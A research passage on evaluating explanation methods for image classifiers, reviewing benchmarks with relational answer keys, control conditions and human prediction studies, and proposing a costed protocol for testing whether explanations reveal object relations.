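Several older benchmarks contain relations, but few have an answer key that includes them. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) uses rendered scenes of simple objects, with 39,761 questions about single objects and 100,000 more complex ones, many about spatial relations. On the single-object questions, the best heatmap method put 85% of its credit on the right object. The answer keys consist of object outlines. For "How many objects are left of the grey cube?", the strictest key contains only the cube, so a heatmap of the cube gets full marks even if the network ignores "left of".

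Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, built cartoon birds from five kinds of part. They remove one part at a time and compare the drop in the network's score with the importance an explanation gives that part. Their training set includes birds with missing parts, so the edited pictures are familiar to the network. They consider evaluation beyond individual concepts "not yet sensible", because most explanations score each feature separately. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extend the approach to black-and-white pictures, tables and time series, still removing one component at a time. The same software could move parts instead of removing them, and the training set could include moved parts too.

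Rules about objects are more common than rules about relations. *Kandinsky Patterns* (Müller and Holzinger, 2019) proposed pictures of simple shapes that follow an exact rule. *Neuro-Symbolic Forward Reasoning* (2021) lists six sets of such pictures, three of which involve spatial relations, such as two objects being close together. *Right for the Right Concept* (2020) introduced CLEVR-Hans7, in which one of seven classes requires a small cyan object in front of two red ones. That class has no planted shortcut, and *Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation* (2025) left it out of its experiments. *COCOLogic-V2* (2026) uses real photographs, but its rules cover only the presence, absence and number of objects.

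| Benchmark | What decides the label or answer | What the answer key contains |
|---|---|---|
| Kandinsky Patterns, Müller and Holzinger | Shapes, colours and counts, with spatial relations in some sets | The rule |
| CLEVR-XAI, Arras and colleagues | Attributes, counts and spatial relations | Object outlines |
| CLEVR-Hans7, *Right for the Right Concept* | Attributes, counts and positions, with a relation between objects in one class | The rule |
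| FunnyBirds, Hesse and colleagues | Which parts a bird has | Measured importance of each part |
| FunnyNodules, Gallée and colleagues | Attributes of one nodule | Attribute values and regions |
| *COCOLogic-V2* | Presence, absence and number of objects | The rule |
| GridVQA-X, Belsare and colleagues | Mostly spatial relations | Object outlines |

A rule in the answer key describes the labels, so researchers still have to check that the network follows it. Keys written by people have the further problem that they reflect human expectations and so test whether an explanation is plausible, as *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, notes. *CLEVR-X* (2022) derives correct written explanations from scene graphs, but these explain why an answer is right rather than why a network gave it.

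Coverage of relations is also uneven. *SpatialChain* (2026), which tests whether the spatial reasoning of vision-language models is faithful, has 641 test examples of "left of" and "right of", but only 3 of "behind" and 4 of "below". A good overall score is therefore weak evidence of how well a model handles "behind".

Every comparison should include simple baselines. In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) built images using one linear and three non-linear rules and found that popular explanation methods often did not significantly outperform random scores or an edge detector. For relations, a suitable baseline is a program that guesses the most common relation for each pair of objects without using the network.

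### Why deletion and insertion scores can't test a relation

The usual automatic test of an explanation, called deletion, removes the highest-ranked pixels first and measures how quickly the model's score falls. A second test, called insertion, starts from a blank picture and restores the same pixels in order. Neither test can show whether the model relies on a relation between objects or only on their co-occurrence, because hiding an object such as a horse removes both.

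The masked-image game showed that a classifier that uses the relation and one that uses only co-occurrence can have the same score on every masked picture, so their deletion and insertion curves can be identical. Researchers can instead rank the relations, break them one at a time with edits that keep the objects, and check whether the highest-ranked relations have the largest relation effects.

### Controls for what the relations add

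Even an explanation that names the right relations may owe its value to something else. Suppose it lists (person, on, horse), (horse, beside, fence) and (dog, in front of, fence). Four comparisons help to isolate the relations:

- **Relations deleted.** The explanation lists only the person, horse, fence and dog.
- **Relations shuffled.** The objects stay paired as before, but the relation words change places: the person is beside the horse, the horse is in front of the fence, and the dog is on the fence.
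- **Equal length.** Three attributes, such as "brown horse", replace the three relations.
- **Randomised model.** The method explains a network with random weights.

The comparison with deleted relations is the most important. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) compares rules about bird parts with rules about their positions, and shows how easily an unmatched comparison misleads. In its example, a rule requiring a head and a body covers 19% of pictures, while "head above body" might cover 54%. But every picture with a head above a body contains both parts. Applied to the same pictures, the rule without the relation would also cover at least 54%, so the relation can't be the reason for the wider coverage.

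Shuffling tests whether the particular relations matter or whether any relation words would do. The shuffled version has to be believable, or people will ignore it, but it also has to differ enough from what they would guess. When *RelateAnything* blanked the picture and left its predictor only the boxes around the objects, the predictor still made the same first choice for 21 to 28% of relations that depend on meaning, compared with 1 to 5% of spatial ones. People can also guess that a person is probably on a horse, so a correct relation may add nothing they didn't already assume.

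Better results with true relations than with shuffled ones don't prove that the true ones help, because the shuffled ones may do harm. *Sparks of Explainability* reports that uninformative explanations made people worse at predicting a classifier than no explanation. Explanations with true relations therefore also have to outperform the version with relations deleted and the version of equal length.

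The randomised model is the easiest control to pass. If replacing the network's weights with random numbers doesn't change the explanation, the explanation can't be describing the network. But a method that retrieves photographs by their predicted labels will give different results for a random network even if its explanations are poor. Arras and colleagues regard such tests as a sanity check, not a direct measure of quality. The co-occurrence classifier is a much harder control because it gives sensible answers for a different reason.

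### Predicting what a model will do

Testing whether an explanation is useful requires a task on which people can be right or wrong. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, had 1,150 people predict a classifier's output in three scenarios, and found that the benefit of attribution maps varied widely across scenarios. In one, the classifier had learned to tell huskies from wolves on biased pictures, so participants who relied on their own knowledge of the animals would predict its output badly. A biased classifier makes a better test than an unbiased one, whose output people can predict just by classifying the picture correctly themselves.

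*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 studies with 50 people each. In the main task, participants saw a picture and explanations for four possible labels, with the label names hidden, and chose the label they thought was correct. With Grad-CAM maps of birds, they chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the model was right but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong, which is about chance. When asked instead to choose the label the model had predicted, they chose correctly 69.2% and 53.6% of the time in those same two cases.

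Hiding the class names is useful in these tests. *AtomEx* (2026) gave 30 people a scorecard for a classifier and six solved examples, then asked them to predict its answers for new photographs without ever telling them what it detects. On the beagle classifier's scorecard, a red group of image regions is worth 5 points, each of the four other groups is worth 2, and the classifier answers "yes" when the total reaches 6. *VisionLogic* (2025) used a similar prediction task of 5 to 7 minutes and added a control group that saw no explanations, so results could be compared with that group as well as with chance.

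Some similar-looking studies test only whether people can read an explanation. *ConEx* (2026) had 58 people match a highlighted concept to one of five candidates, and Bilgiç et al. (2026), in *Disentangling Hallucinations*, had 200 people name the object a heatmap pointed to. A person could read "person on horse" correctly and still be wrong about the classifier.

Language models could replace people in a cheap pilot, as in *ConSim* (2025). But according to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), a language model can predict the output without using the explanation. A pilot therefore needs cases in which different classifiers give different answers for the same picture, so that the language model can't predict the answer from the picture alone.

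### Finding a fault nobody has mentioned

An explanation that helps people find an unexpected fault would be more valuable than one that confirms a fault they already suspect. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) planted shortcuts in image models and told one of two randomly assigned groups of practitioners about the possible shortcuts beforehand. It concludes that explanations can reveal a visible shortcut if people know about it in advance, but casts doubt on whether explanations help people find unknown ones.

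*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this. It compares explanations of models with and without a shortcut, and argues that some methods do produce detectably different explanations for the two. The two findings are compatible, because a computer that has examples from both models may detect a difference that a person looking at one model doesn't notice.

Relational explanations might do better than heatmaps because they can describe a fault in words, such as "person and horse, in any position", while people have to work out the fault from a heatmap themselves. There is little direct evidence for this yet. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), computer science students marked the concepts they thought were spurious, but there were only six students, and telling them to look for spurious concepts already revealed that there might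 be a fault.

### Why preference ratings are weak evidence

People can like an explanation that doesn't help them. Kim and colleagues found that participants who saw Grad-CAM maps believed 72.4% of the model's correct predictions about birds and 67.2% of its incorrect ones. Across the studies, participants still preferred a model with explanations. To choose a model without them, they wanted it to be on average 6.2% more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9% more accurate for high-risk uses.

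People's ratings of their own understanding are no more reliable. In the same studies, the average rating fell from 3.8 to 3.5 out of 5 after participants learned how well they had done. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises *HIVE* for relying on fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, because people differ greatly in how they use such scales. The bird experts who ranked CoReX's explanations also rated official species descriptions highly, though these contain no information about the network.

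### How many people a study needs

Suppose people predict a model correctly 70% of the time without relations and 80% of the time with them. The number of independent judgements needed in each group is about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two accuracies. The value 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For 70% and 80%, the result is $7.84\times0.37/0.01\approx290$. Telling 70% from 75% takes about 1,250.

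Answers from the same person are not independent. If each person gives 20 answers and any two of them correlate at 0.1, the study needs $1+19\times0.1=2.9$ times as many answers as it would if they were all independent. Each group then needs about 840 answers, or 42 people. *Too Much of the Same* (2026), in which each participant classified 150 images, used a mixed-effects model to account for differences between people.

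The differences between people can be much larger. In Kim and colleagues' main task, individual scores with Grad-CAM on correctly classified birds had a standard deviation of 33 points. With that spread, detecting a 10-point difference between two groups' average scores would take about 174 people per group. Groups of 50 would reliably detect only differences of about 19 points or more. A study with 30 people or fewer can find a large benefit, but finding none is weak evidence that none exists.

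### A complete protocol

The following protocol combines these tests. The sizes and thresholds are suggestions, which researchers should fix before they collect any data.

1. **Make the pictures.** Render several pairs of objects, such as a person and a horse or a cup and a box, with one on the other and with one beside the other. *Stranger Things* proposes rendering the same pair in its usual arrangement and in a different one, and its software can already do so.
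2. **Train the networks.** Train 10 relation classifiers and 10 co-occurrence classifiers. Keep those that pass the movement checks and whose accuracy on ordinary pictures differs by no more than one point.
3. **Test the explanations.** Adjust the method on half of the networks, then explain 200 pictures for each of the others and count hits and false alarms. At a minute per picture, 2,000 explanations take about 33 hours of computing.
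4. **Repeat on photographs.** Train new networks on photographs of riders and of people standing beside horses, and count hits and false alarms again.
5. **Test people.** Divide 1,500 people into five groups of 300. One group sees no explanation, and the others see objects only, objects with relations, objects with shuffled relations, or objects with an equal number of attributes. Half of each group studies a relation classifier and half a co-occurrence classifier. Everyone sees 12 ordinary examples with the classifier's answers, then predicts its answers for 9 pictures of one object beside the other.
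6. **Look for the fault.** Tell the people who studied a co-occurrence classifier that its job is to find riders, and have them describe a photograph it would get wrong. Raters who don't know the groups count how many describe a person who is near a horse but not on it.

Both kinds of classifier give the same answers on the 12 examples, so only the explanation can show which kind a person has. Someone who always predicts "no" for the "beside" pictures will be right about every relation classifier and wrong about every co-occurrence classifier. Without a useful explanation, average accuracy should therefore be 50%, whatever people know about horses. This design also stops a language model from bypassing the explanation in a pilot.

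A person who works out the rule will probably get nearly all 9 predictions right, so the 9 answers are far from independent. The analysis should therefore count each person once, as correct if most of their 9 predictions are right. Groups of 300 are then large enough to distinguish 70% of people being correct from 80%, or 50% from 62%.

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Hits exceed false alarms by at least 50 points on rendered pictures and photographs | The method detects relations the networks use |
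| Hits and false alarms are about equal | The method describes the picture, and testing people is pointless |
| The difference appears only on rendered pictures | The method is not ready for photographs |
| People with relations do at least 10 points better than those with objects only and those with attributes | The relations help people predict the model |
| People with relations do no better than those with attributes | Any benefit comes from the extra detail |
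| People with relations beat only those with shuffled relations | The shuffled relations did harm, and the true ones may not help |
| People predict better but don't find the fault | The explanation helps with prediction, but not with checking a model for unknown faults |

Paying 1,500 participants for 15 minutes each would cost £4,950 at the £13.20 an hour that *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) paid. Platform fees, a pilot and replacements for people who fail attention checks might bring this to £8,000. Training a few dozen small networks should add no more than several hundred pounds. The main expense is probably three to six months of a researcher's time. Kim and colleagues also found payments a minor cost, at $70 for one study of 50 people, and say the real obstacle is designing the study and its interface. A group with less money can stop after the third step, which needs no participants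 and is enough to rule out a method that gives the same explanation for both kinds of network.
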